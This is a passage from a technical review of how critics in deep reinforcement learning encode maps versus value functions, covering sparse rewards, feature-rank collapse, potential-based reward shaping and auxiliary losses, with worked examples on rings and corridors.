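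This design also makes the critic easier to interpret. Its output is a distance between embeddings, with no readout that would let very different features give the same value, so its predictions directly constrain how the embeddings are arranged. If we know how far a state's embedding is from many goal embeddings, we know roughly where it lies among them, much as distances to several landmarks fix a position.

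Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, plotted the predictions of two such critics in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot has to start by moving away from its goal. The critic with 4 layers gave high values to positions near the start, which is close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. The critic with 64 layers gave high values at the goal, and its values decreased gradually back along the corridor leading there. Both had the same training objective, so predicting many goals does not guarantee that a critic learns the maze's layout. A small network can instead learn straight-line distance, which is easy to compute from coordinates and often roughly right.

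The plots are visual evidence from one maze, but two other experiments support the idea that depth matters. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same stream of data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but when the collector was shallow, the data covered less of the environment and both learners did badly. They also trained agents only on starts and goals up to 3 units apart and tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest of these goals, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest, which requires joining short routes the agent had seen separately.

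Even these critics may not represent all places in equal detail. In a task where a simulated humanoid walks to a goal, the 64-layer network spread out its embeddings of states near the goal, while the 4-layer network packed them into a tight cluster. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks devote more capacity to states that matter for the task. The agent also visits these states more often, which could explain the result too, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

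One way to measure how well a critic's embeddings map a maze is to compare embedding distances with route distances, the lengths of the shortest paths through the maze. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,000 pairs of states and goals in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*. They point out that places far apart by route also tend to be far apart in a straight line, so even if a critic ignored the walls, its embedding distances would still correlate highly with route distances.

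They therefore built a second test that compared two state-goal pairs at a time. The two pairs had straight-line distances within the same 1-unit range, but their routes differed in length by at least 10 units. The score was how often the critic gave the longer route the larger embedding distance. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and ranking by straight-line distance scores roughly the same. The test used the same 81,007 comparisons for every critic.

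Klein and colleagues mainly aimed to compare two kinds of embedding space. In a flat space, the volume around a point grows slowly with distance. In a hyperbolic space it grows exponentially, like the number of branches in a tree, which suits mazes whose corridors keep dividing. Critics with hyperbolic embeddings ordered the matched pairs correctly more often than flat critics of the same depth. Klein and colleagues also calculated the direction in which a small change in the robot's position would most increase the critic's prediction. When the goal was behind a wall, this direction tended to point at the wall for flat critics but not for hyperbolic ones. Part of the map in a critic can therefore come from its architecture rather than its training signal.

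A single correlation can also hide the scale at which a map is accurate. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) measured the rank correlation between embedding distance and path length in a large maze, for embeddings with different time horizons. It did so separately for near pairs, at most eight steps apart, and far pairs:

| Time horizon | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pairs | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
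| Far pairs | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

At a horizon of 1, the embeddings order nearby places almost perfectly but don't encode which distant places are further away. At a horizon of 256, they are best at long distances and much worse at short ones. Testing only nearby pairs would therefore make the horizon-1 embeddings look excellent and the horizon-256 embeddings look mediocre.

Features can encode an accurate map of the environment without affecting what the agent does. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) replaced the code that told an agent which goal to reach with a list of random numbers for each goal cell. These random codes identified the goal but had no relation to distance. In a large maze, the agent scored 31.9 with random codes, 30.0 with codes built from exact path lengths, and 32.2 with learned codes. These differences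 are well within the noise. The agent seems to have used the goal code as little more than a label.

### Pairs of states that separate a map from a value function

These experiments suggest how to test an ordinary critic, trained on one reward. A map and a value function give similar distances for many pairs of states, so the useful pairs are those where the distances differ. The table below gives the distances between features on the ring, with V at γ = 0.9 as the value feature and the two one-wave modes as the map. Each column is scaled so that its largest distance is 1.

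| Pair of states | Steps apart | Distance in the map | Distance in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and its neighbour | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| The two states at distance 2 from the goal | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The goal and the opposite state | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The pair of states that are far apart but have equal values fully distinguishes the two hypotheses, but a test on randomly chosen pairs would include many like the goal and the opposite state, which do not distinguish them at all.

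Pairs of nearby states with different values should be just as informative, but they are hard to find. Suppose every move is reversible, no reward is negative and the agent acts optimally. The agent can step from any state to a neighbour and continue from there, so each state's value is at least γ times that of any neighbour. At γ = 0.99, the values of adjacent states therefore differ by at most about 1 per cent, and those of states ten steps apart by less than 10 per cent.

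Nearby pairs provide good evidence only if something in the environment breaks these conditions. A row of heavily penalized tiles would work, because the cells on either side of it are two steps apart for a random walk but can have very different values. A ledge that the agent can drop off but not climb would also work. In an ordinary maze with one goal, most of the evidence has to come from distant pairs.

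The pairs should also match on anything else that could make their features similar. A convolutional network gives similar features to similar images even before training, so each comparison should include the same network with its initial random weights, as Halvagal and colleagues did. Comparing only pairs with the same best action removes the effect of the policy, which matters most when the actor and critic share a network. Matching on straight-line distance, as Klein and colleagues did, avoids mistaking a critic that ignores the walls for one that represents the maze's layout. If distant pairs with equal values have different surroundings, the test can also distinguish a value code from a merged maze.

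### Moving the goal and leaving the walls

Comparing even well-chosen pairs covers only one critic trained on one goal. Moving the reward within a fixed environment would be a sharper test, but neither Garcin and colleagues nor Halvagal and colleagues did this. The closest they came was training agents on one Atari game and then another, which changes the layout, rewards and images together.

Suppose we move the goal on the ring two states clockwise. Of the two states that were at distance 2 from the old goal, one becomes the new goal and the other is now opposite it. If V is the only feature, the distance between these two states goes from 0, the smallest possible, to 1, the largest. In the map, the distance is 1 both before and after the move.

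We can compare deep networks using tables of similarities between all pairs of states, as the maze study did. Comparing the activations directly would not work, because two training runs can arrange the same information differently across their units. The comparison needs several critics for each goal, with different random starting weights. If the tables differ no more between goals than between repeated runs on the same goal, the features do not depend measurably on where the reward is. If they differ much more between goals, some of their content is specific to the reward.

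One version of the experiment has to hold the policy fixed, so that all the critics evaluate the same random walk with the goal in different places. In a second version, each agent learns its own policy, and any extra difference between the tables comes from the agents' behaviour.

Another way to test whether a critic's features are good enough for a new goal is to freeze them, move the reward, and fit only the readout weights to the new values. Features that form a map should allow a good fit, while features specific to the old goal should not. But a layer with more units than the maze has cells can often fit any list of values exactly, whatever its features represent. The last shared layer in the maze study had 128 units, which could be enough to fit any values on a maze of up to 128 cells. The readout therefore has to be fitted on some states and tested on the others, and the same test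 has to be run on an untrained network. If the trained features predict the new values no better than the untrained ones, training on the old goal added nothing useful for the new one.

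## How sparse and shaped rewards change the critic

A task's designer decides how often the agent receives reward and whether to add bonuses that guide it. These choices change the targets that the critic learns from without changing the environment's layout. If the reward is sparse, such as a single reward for reaching a goal, the critic has only zeros to predict until the agent first gets there. Reward shaping adds extra reward for progress, and it can change the critic's values by almost any amount without changing the best behaviour.

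### Before the agent finds any reward

Until the agent finds reward, every TD target is γV(s′), the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state. The only solution to the Bellman equation is then zero in every state, and training pushes the critic's output towards it. The critic can reach zero by shrinking its features, shrinking its readout weights, or making the features orthogonal to the readout weights.

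Suppose the reward is always zero, and a critic has two features and a readout frozen at (0.6, 0.8). For a state with features (2, 1), it predicts a value of 2. Training a single head changes the features only along its readout, so they move to (0.8, −0.6), where the prediction is 0 but the features are not. If a second head has the readout (0.8, −0.6), it also has to predict 0, and only the features (0, 0) satisfy both heads. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that when the reward is zero, a very large ensemble with frozen readouts drives the features of every state to zero.

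The features lose their fine modes first. To measure the loss, Lyle and colleagues define the feature rank as the number of singular values of the feature table, scaled for the number of states, that exceed a small cutoff. On the ring of eight states with γ = 0.9 and a random walk, suppose eight features start with all eight singular values equal to 1, and the cutoff is 0.01. The rank then falls as follows:

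| Training time t | Feature rank | Modes above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | all |
| 2.6 | 7 | all except the alternating mode |
| 4 | 5 | constant, one-wave, two-wave |
| 10 | 3 | constant, one-wave |
| 20 | 1 | constant |
| 50 | 0 | none |

At t = 10 the features are still a reasonable map of the ring, but the one-wave modes that form it have shrunk to 3 per cent of their starting size. By t = 20 the critic has the same features in every state, apart from traces below the cutoff. Many researchers use an effective rank, which counts how many of the largest singular values are needed to make up nearly all of the total. This measure ignores overall size, so it would settle at 1 here and would not show the final collapse.

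The training loss does not reveal the problem either. Lyle and colleagues point out that in a sparse-reward environment, a network that can output only zero has a low Bellman error from the start. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly observes that, for agents that learn a model of their world, the value loss tends to zero where rewards are close to zero, however accurate the critic is.

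How easily a critic can learn from the first reward the agent finds depends on the state of its network. If the critic outputs zero only because its readout weights are zero, it still has its features and can adapt quickly, but if all its hidden units output zero, adapting is harder because a standard ReLU unit passes no gradient while its input is negative. Actor-critic agents can also get stuck in a loop. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier findings on TD3, an algorithm whose actor improves by following the slope of the critic's predictions. If TD3 meets no reward early on, the value function it is learning is flat almost everywhere, so the actor has no slope to follow and neither network changes much.

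### Feature rank in Atari games

Lyle and colleagues (2022) compared *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring, with *Pong*, where someone scores every few seconds. On each game they trained a double DQN (a DQN modified to overestimate values less), the same agent with random cumulants as an auxiliary task, and QR-DQN, whose heads predict many quantiles of the return. They measured feature rank on 5,000 states from each agent checkpoint, using three random seeds.

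Feature rank fell consistently only where reward was sparse, and it fell most in QR-DQN. The two-head example suggests that this is because a QR-DQN agent has many separately initialised heads, which all have to predict zero before any reward arrives. When the critic also had to predict random cumulants, it kept a higher rank in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The contrast is less clear across all 57 Atari games. Lyle and colleagues found that Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, lost rank after the first 10 million frames in most games, including many with frequent reward. The dense-reward games differed in that rank rose first, as the critic learned to separate similar-looking screens with different targets. The later decline surprised them because an improving agent sees more varied states, which should raise the rank.

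In the games where Rainbow fell short of human level, agents with a high feature rank also tended to do better than those with a low rank, which scored less than half of the average human score. The causation could run either way, since an agent that finds more reward gives its critic more to represent. Better evidence of a causal link comes from a version of *Pong* without the penalty for conceding a point, where one agent's features collapsed and it solved the game only after they had recovered. This result comes from a single seed and shows only that collapse can come before a failure to learn, not that it causes one.

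### Critics that lose rank and keep learning

Later work has weakened the case for a link between rank and performance. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on why networks lose the ability to fit new targets. It reports that several groups saw rank and performance fall together, and that sparse rewards may make this worse. It also describes a large study of agents trained on fixed datasets, where the relationship depended on the learning rate and activation function. In that study, only a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified agents that had failed to learn.

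Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, distinguished rank loss from unlimited growth in the critic's values. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC) agents, which get a bonus for unpredictable actions, mostly on simulated walking and running tasks that give reward at every step. They used very wide critics and made up to 16 updates per step of experience, which strains a critic. An automatic check stopped any run whose loss or values exploded.

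On HalfCheetah, a running task, the critics lost much of their rank when learning began, and more than three quarters of their units went dormant. Returns still rose, and the guard stopped none of these runs. On two other tasks, some seeds failed and others did not, even with identical settings. How fast the values grew in the first 10,000 steps of learning predicted which runs would fail, with a score of 0.78 on one task and 0.98 on the other, where 0.5 is chance. The share of dormant units scored below 0.4 on both. A fall in rank after learning had begun predicted failure about as well as value growth did, but when its start could be timed, it usually came slightly after the values began to climb.

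*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that low rank need not be a bad sign. Among PPO and TD3 agents on two control tasks, the critics in the highest-return runs had lower effective-rank entropy, which measures how evenly a critic's features are spread over different directions. The relationship was not steady and varied with the task and algorithm.

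These results fit the idea that critics drop distinctions their task does not require, since a critic that compressed its features towards a single value function would have a low rank and could still predict well. The results do not establish this idea, because rank measures how many directions the features span, not which ones. On the ring, for example, the three smoothest modes and the three reward-driven features r, Pr and P²r both have rank 3, but only the smooth modes distinguish left from right.

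### After the first reward

Once the agent has found a goal and learned the way to it, its values become a measure of closeness. If reaching the goal is worth 1, moves always succeed and the agent takes the shortest route, then

V(s) = γ^d(s)

where d(s) is the number of steps from s to the goal. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) shows the pattern in a simulated four-legged robot crossing a maze. As the robot's distance to the goal fell over an episode, V(s) rose with it. A second agent never left the area around its starting point, and its value estimates were noisy and had no trend.

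Plotted over a maze, the values in this field follow the corridors and bend around walls. Taking logarithms turns them into exact step counts, but only to the goal. If moves are reversible, the difference between the step counts d(s) and d(s′) is never more than the true distance between s and s′, so the field can make two places look closer than they are but never further apart.

How misleading this is depends on where the goal is. In a corridor with the goal at one end, the differences in d equal the true distances for every pair of cells, so no test of distances could distinguish the value field from a full map. In an open room of five cells by five, with moves up, down, left and right, the field gives the right distance for 200 of the 300 pairs of cells when the goal is in a corner, but for only 96 when it is in the centre. A test on randomly chosen pairs would therefore be more misleading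 with the goal in the corner.

Values also shrink with distance from the goal. At γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps from the goal has a value of 0.0066, and its neighbours differ from it by less than 0.0001. An ordinary critic's errors would hide differences that small, so in distant parts of a large environment the critic distinguishes states little better than it did before the agent found the goal. Adding goals doesn't necessarily help. If the ring has a second goal opposite the first, every state has the same value as the state opposite it, so the values don't show which half of the ring the agent is in.

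### Rewards at every step

For a fixed policy, V = Mr, where M is the successor matrix. If the only reward is 1 at a single goal, V is one column of M, so it depends only on the transitions and on which state is the goal. The ring has eight such value functions, one for each goal. If every state can have its own reward, V is a sum of all the columns weighted by the rewards, and a suitable choice of rewards can produce any list of values.

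Frequent reward therefore gives the critic more to predict, but not necessarily more about the environment's layout. If a maze rewards the agent according to the colour of the floor, the critic has to represent the colours, and it needs to represent the corridors only as far as they determine which colours come next. The alternating rewards on the ring were the extreme case. The early rise in rank that Lyle and colleagues saw in dense-reward games could come from features that sort states by the next few rewards, so it is not evidence that the critic represented the layout better.

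### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards when an agent would take too long to find a sparse one, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential φ(s) for every state, usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.

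We can see the effect on the critic by adding up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounted in the usual way:

γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) cancels with −γφ(s₁), the term γ²φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²φ(s₂), and so on down the path. Only −φ(s₀) is left. The total is the same whatever the agent does after s₀, so for any policy

V′(s) = V(s) − φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − φ(s)

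where V′ and Q′ are the values under the shaped reward. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that these identities hold for any policy, which means that shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

If an episode ends at step T, the sum also contains a last term, γᵀφ(s_T), which disappears only if terminal states have a potential of zero. Suppose a corridor of four cells has an exit worth 1 at the right end and an exit worth 0 at the left end. Let γ = 0.9, and let φ be 10 at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere. From the leftmost cell, an agent's shaped return is 9 if it leaves at once and 7.29 if it walks to the other exit, so it leaves at once, although walking is optimal in the original task. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the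 Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero at the last state of an episode that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that potential-based shaping is necessary only if the guarantee has to hold without further assumptions about the transitions and the original reward. In a particular environment, other bonuses may be harmless.

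### A corridor with an empty critic

Without the left-hand exit, the corridor has four cells and the goal is cell 4. Any action in cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values for cells 1 to 4 are 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00.

If the potential equals these values, so that φ = V, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0. Every other step towards the goal also earns 0, and finishing in cell 4 earns 1 − 1.00 = 0. Stepping left from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.81 = −0.15.

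| Cell | V and φ | Q, left | Q, right | V′ | Q′, left | Q′, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 4 (goal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy is still to walk right, but a critic that predicts state values, as PPO's does, now has to output zero everywhere. It would represent neither the goal nor the corridor. Its training targets would be the same as those of a critic whose agent had never found a reward, and its features would be under the same pressure to collapse. The PPO agent could still behave perfectly, because its actor learns directly from the −0.15 penalty and does not need the critic to predict it.

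The critic's shaped values are all zero only once the policy is optimal. For an agent that steps left or right at random, they are −0.34, −0.34, −0.24 and 0, which is how much return the agent loses from each state by acting randomly instead of optimally. They shrink towards zero as the agent improves, so a copy of the critic saved early in training would contain more information than the final one.

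A Q-value critic keeps more information, since its values still rank the actions and contain the distance to the goal. In cells 2 and 3, Q′ for moving left is exactly −0.19 times V, so an interpreter who knew this could rebuild the closeness field from the values of actions the agent never takes.

Applying the reward-recovery formula to Q′ returns the shaped reward, which is −0.15 for stepping left in cell 2, 0 for stepping right there, and 0 at the goal. The reward of 1 that defines the task does not appear in the result, and we can recover it only if we know φ and subtract the shaping term.

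### Any picture the designer likes

We can give the state-value critic any list of values f by setting φ = V − f, which makes the shaped values V′ = f. Suppose f is the original values in reverse order: 1.00, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The potential is then −0.27, −0.09, 0.09 and 0.27. Steps to the right earn 0.19, 0.17 and 0.15, and finishing earns 0.73. The optimal policy still walks right to the goal, but the critic's highest value is in the cell furthest from the goal.

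*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the reward functions that lead to the same object, such as a policy or a Q-function. An object can't distinguish more rewards than the object it was computed from. We can compute optimal behaviour from the optimal Q-function, but shaping changes the Q-function without changing the behaviour, so the Q-function is strictly more informative about the training reward. Some of that extra information may only reflect hints the designer added through shaping.

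Potentials used in practice are usually rough guesses at V, and the critic has to learn whatever the guess leaves out. Klassen describes grid experiments by Ng and colleagues in which each step had a reward of −1 and the potential was based on the distance to the goal in an open grid. Suppose that moves always succeed, there is no discounting, and φ is minus the number of steps that would be needed if there were no walls. In an open room φ equals V, so V′ is zero. If a wall turns a two-step trip into a ten-step detour, V is −10, φ is −2 and V′ is −8. A distance-based potential can therefore shift the critic's target from closeness to the goal towards the extra steps that walls add, although the network may represent that target in many ways.

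Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1), as long as the episode never ends. On the ring with one goal and γ = 0.99, subtracting the average reward of 0.125 from every step is equivalent to using a constant potential of 12.5. This removes the large offset that all the values share, leaving 1.29 at the goal and −0.67 at the opposite state, with the differences between states unchanged. The plasticity survey describes research that found that networks tend to store such an offset in their weights, which enlarges a few directions in the features at the expense of the rest. Removing the offset could therefore change a critic's features considerably without changing the information the agent needs to choose actions.

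### Shaping as a different starting point

In the corridor, the two critics differ at the end of training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a shaped and an unshaped critic can differ by the same amount throughout training. The proof compares two tabular Q-learning agents that learn from the same sequence of experiences. One receives the shaping reward γφ(s′) − φ(s). The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial Q-values are higher by φ(s). At the first update, γφ(s′) − φ(s) enters the first agent's error through its reward and the second agent's error through its initial values, so both tables change by the same amount. The gap between them is still φ(s), and the same argument applies to every later update.

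Most agents choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, and φ(s) is the same for every action in that state. The two agents therefore have the same probability of taking each action at every point in training, even though their tables end up at Q − φ and Q.

The starting Q-values also affect how quickly an agent benefits from shaping. Müller and Kudenko used φ = V, which should be the most helpful potential, on a 25 × 25 grid. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though it took longer to become steady. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can recognise the good ones, and an agent that starts at −1 tends to repeat whichever mediocre action it tried first.

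*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping* warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the values. A network has no separate entry for each state to which φ(s) could be added, and an update for one state changes its predictions for others. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential, relying on the fact that such changes preserve the optimal policies. The critic's target, V − φ, then changes whenever the potential does, even if the environment and policy stay the same.

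Kim, Jang and Han (2025) use a moving potential of this kind in *VRAIL*. They repeatedly fit a simple function to a DQN agent's state values, then use that function as the potential for the next round of training. They chose the value function because it measures how close the agent is to its goal. In a small taxi-driving game, plain DQN succeeded with 8 of 10 seeds, and DQN with a linear potential succeeded with all 10. If the fitted potential became accurate, the state values under the shaped reward would approach zero, and most of what the agent had learned about its task would be in the potential.

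### Bonuses that change the task

Bonuses without the potential form can change which policy is optimal. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 for every step and receives 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the rider can gain reward forever by going back and forth. A potential that rises by 3 with each step forward would also subtract 3 for each step back, and the round trip would lose 2. Researchers in the 1990s ran into this problem in a more realistic simulation, where the agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

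If each step to the right in the four-cell corridor earns a bonus of 0.3 and steps to the left carry no penalty, the optimal agent shuttles between cells 2 and 3 and never enters the goal. The values of the four cells are 1.72, 1.58, 1.42 and 1.00, falling towards the goal. The values of the potential-based critic with the reversed values also fall towards the goal, but its agent walks straight there. With a bonus of 0.2, the values still fall towards the goal (1.27, 1.19, 1.10 and 1.00), but the agent reaches it, so 0.2 is one of the harmless exceptions to the converse that Ng and colleagues proved.

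The slope of the values therefore cannot show which way an agent will go, but rewards recovered from Q-values and known transitions can. For the shuttling agent, the recovered rewards are 0.3 for the step from cell 2 to cell 3 and 0 for the step back. For the potential-based agent, they are 0.17 and −0.17 for the same two steps.

Potentials that depend on the action are an intermediate case. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that they preserve the optimal policy only if we add the potential back to the final Q-values, because Q′ = Q − φ(s,a) can subtract a different amount from each action. If φ is −0.3 for moving left from cell 2 and 0 for moving right, then Q′ is 0.96 for left and 0.81 for right, even though right is the best action. An agent that adds the potential back before choosing would still go right, but someone who read the highest Q-value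 directly from the critic would predict that it goes left.

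## How auxiliary losses change the critic

Shaping changes the values a critic has to predict. An auxiliary loss leaves the values alone and makes the network predict something else from the same features, so that training minimises

value loss + c × auxiliary loss

The weight c sets how strongly the extra task affects the features. The extra prediction has its own output layers, which the agent does not need after training. The equation V = Φw leaves most of Φ undetermined, so an auxiliary loss can change almost everything in the features without changing the critic's output.

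Designers usually add auxiliary losses to make agents learn faster, but we can infer little about the features from faster learning. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020) point out in *Temporally Extended Auxiliary Tasks* that the extra gradients may lead a network to the features it would have learned without them, but sooner, or to different features.

We can sort auxiliary losses by whether their targets change under the intervention that defines reward content, which moves the reward and holds the policy fixed. The targets stay the same for random cumulants and for predictions of future observations. They change for reward prediction and for losses that compare states by the rewards that follow them. They also change when extra heads predict the task's own reward under other policies or discount factors, but in that case the effect on the features depends on how the designer initialises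 the readouts.

### Targets without reward

When the auxiliary loss uses random cumulants and many frozen readouts, the features become value functions of random rewards, and the smooth modes of P dominate them. If the agent sees images, these rewards can be random functions of the image. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that improves the features even when no gradient from the main task reaches them.

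Successor features use the features themselves as the signal. The target for a state is

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

starting from s₀ = s. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal used the raw image instead of φ, so their network predicted a discounted sum of future images. The sum looks odd as a picture, but each pixel is simply a signal with its own value function. If the image of the eight-state ring were eight pixels with only the agent's position lit, the eight predictions for a state would be its row of the successor matrix.

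They expected predictions over longer horizons to help more, and tested this in three scenarios of VizDoom, a first-person 3D game. Their actor-critic agent learned when it trained on stretches of 128 steps and usually failed with stretches of 8. Adding image prediction restored learning at 8 steps. Longer horizons were not consistently better, though, and performance depended heavily on c. Even a horizon of zero helped. In that case the target is just the current image, which contains nothing about transitions, so the improvement isn't evidence that the network had learned a map.

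In latent self-prediction, a forward model predicts the features at the next step from the current ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that this has an apparent defect, because the prediction error is zero when the features are the same in every state. In theory, the features avoid this collapse if the forward model learns much faster than they do, for the same reason that fast readouts keep the columns of Φ distinct in TD training.

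*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the eigenvalues of P are real and positive, the smoothest set of modes is the only stable one under self-prediction. TD learning with varied rewards has the same stable set, so the two losses should produce similar features. With negative eigenvalues they can differ. On a ring where the agent moves to a neighbouring state at every step, the alternating mode flips sign each time and is perfectly predictable, so self-prediction creates no pressure to remove it, whereas TD training removes it first.

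A feature's smoothness also doesn't depend on whether it is relevant to reward. Suppose the agent on the ring stays put half the time, which makes the eigenvalues 1, 0.85, 0.5, 0.15 and 0. Suppose there is also a lamp that switches on or off with probability 0.01 per step and affects nothing else. The lamp adds a mode with eigenvalue 0.98, which is larger than the eigenvalue of any mode that describes the agent's position. Two features trained by self-prediction alone would learn the constant mode and the lamp. The value function would not depend on the lamp, because no reward does. Voelcker and colleagues model distractions as a second process like this, which runs alongside the task and earns no reward.

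Predicting the next observation, instead of the next features, gives the leading singular vectors of P. When P is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, these are the smooth modes again. In the two-state example, where the agent leaves A half the time and B a quarter of the time, a single self-predictive feature is constant, while a single observation-predicting feature is 0.66 in A and 0.75 in B. Observation prediction also depends on how the states look. Voelcker and colleagues prove that changing how they look only changes the basis in which TD learning and self-prediction express their solutions, but can leave observation prediction with features that have no clear relation to P.

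From this analysis, Voelcker and colleagues concluded that observation prediction is better for learning features when used alone, and self-prediction is better when added to a value loss. Tests on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, partly confirmed this, with surprising exceptions in some games. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), adding self-prediction to a critic that learns from its current policy's data was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the critic keep information when the reward is uninformative.

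*Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) examined features directly, in agents that foraged in a small world seen from above. Without an auxiliary loss, the features spread the states around the reward over more of the available space. With a loss for predicting the next step, the layout of the features resembled the global structure of the environment. With a loss that only pushed the features of different states apart, the features spaced the states evenly, regardless of which led to which. These descriptions come from plots of the features. All three agents learned the task when their networks were large enough, so their behaviour would not have revealed the difference.

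The third agent's loss is one half of a contrastive loss. Only the other half, which pulls consecutive states together, carries information about transitions, so how much of a map a contrastive critic contains depends on the balance between the two halves.

Inverse dynamics prediction requires the network to predict the action taken between two consecutive states from their features, so the features must keep whatever an action changes. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) trained an encoder on forward prediction, inverse prediction and state reconstruction, and kept gradients from the actor and critic from reaching it. When the reward changed, they kept the encoder and retrained only the layers above it. An encoder trained this way on data from random exploration cannot contain anything about the reward, but if the data come from the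 agent's own policy, the reward can still affect the features through the agent's behaviour.

Recent agents often combine several of these losses. The value network in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) has two heads for long-term value and one each for the next observation, the next features and short-term value. A small adapter network sits between the shared features and the self-prediction loss, so the loss constrains those features less directly. Low self-prediction error is therefore weaker evidence about the shared features than it would be without the adapter.

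### Targets that depend on reward

To predict the immediate reward on the ring with one goal, the features only need to distinguish the goal from the other seven states. With latent self-prediction added, the features must also predict their own next values. They then need to distinguish a state beside the goal from one further away, because the two have different futures.

*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) tests the combination of reward and latent-prediction losses on a counting task. Each observation shows several objects whose positions change at random at every step, and the reward is 1 when the number of objects equals a fixed target. Training on the reward alone separated the observations only coarsely, and training on latent prediction alone collapsed them into a single cluster. Training on both produced nine clusters organised by count, even though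 the reward takes only two values. A decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions from these features. When the researchers replaced the reward with a fixed random target of 256 numbers, the decoder recovered the positions and part of the shape and colour information.

Latent self-prediction is therefore independent of reward only when it is used alone. Its targets are the critic's own features, so if another loss has put reward information into a state's features, self-prediction spreads that information to the states that lead to it. The result also depends on whether the forward model receives the action. On the ring, a clockwise step leads towards the goal from one side and away from it on the other. A forward model that receives the action needs different features for the two sides, while one that only predicts the average next step of a random walk can use the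 same features for both.

Bisimulation losses specify how far apart the features of any two states should be. For a fixed policy, the target distance between states s and t is

d(s,t) = c_R |r(s) − r(t)| + c_T W(s,t)

where W(s,t) is the average distance between the states' possible successors, after pairing them up so as to make this average as small as possible. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives this definition, in which c_R is positive and c_T is at least 0 and below 1, and describes the usual loss, the squared gap between the distance in the features and d(s,t).

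The bisimulation target can distinguish states that have the same value. Suppose state X gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while state Y gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1.11 and then ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, X and Y both have a value of about 1. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, their bisimulation distance is 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 2, because the rewards arrive at different times.

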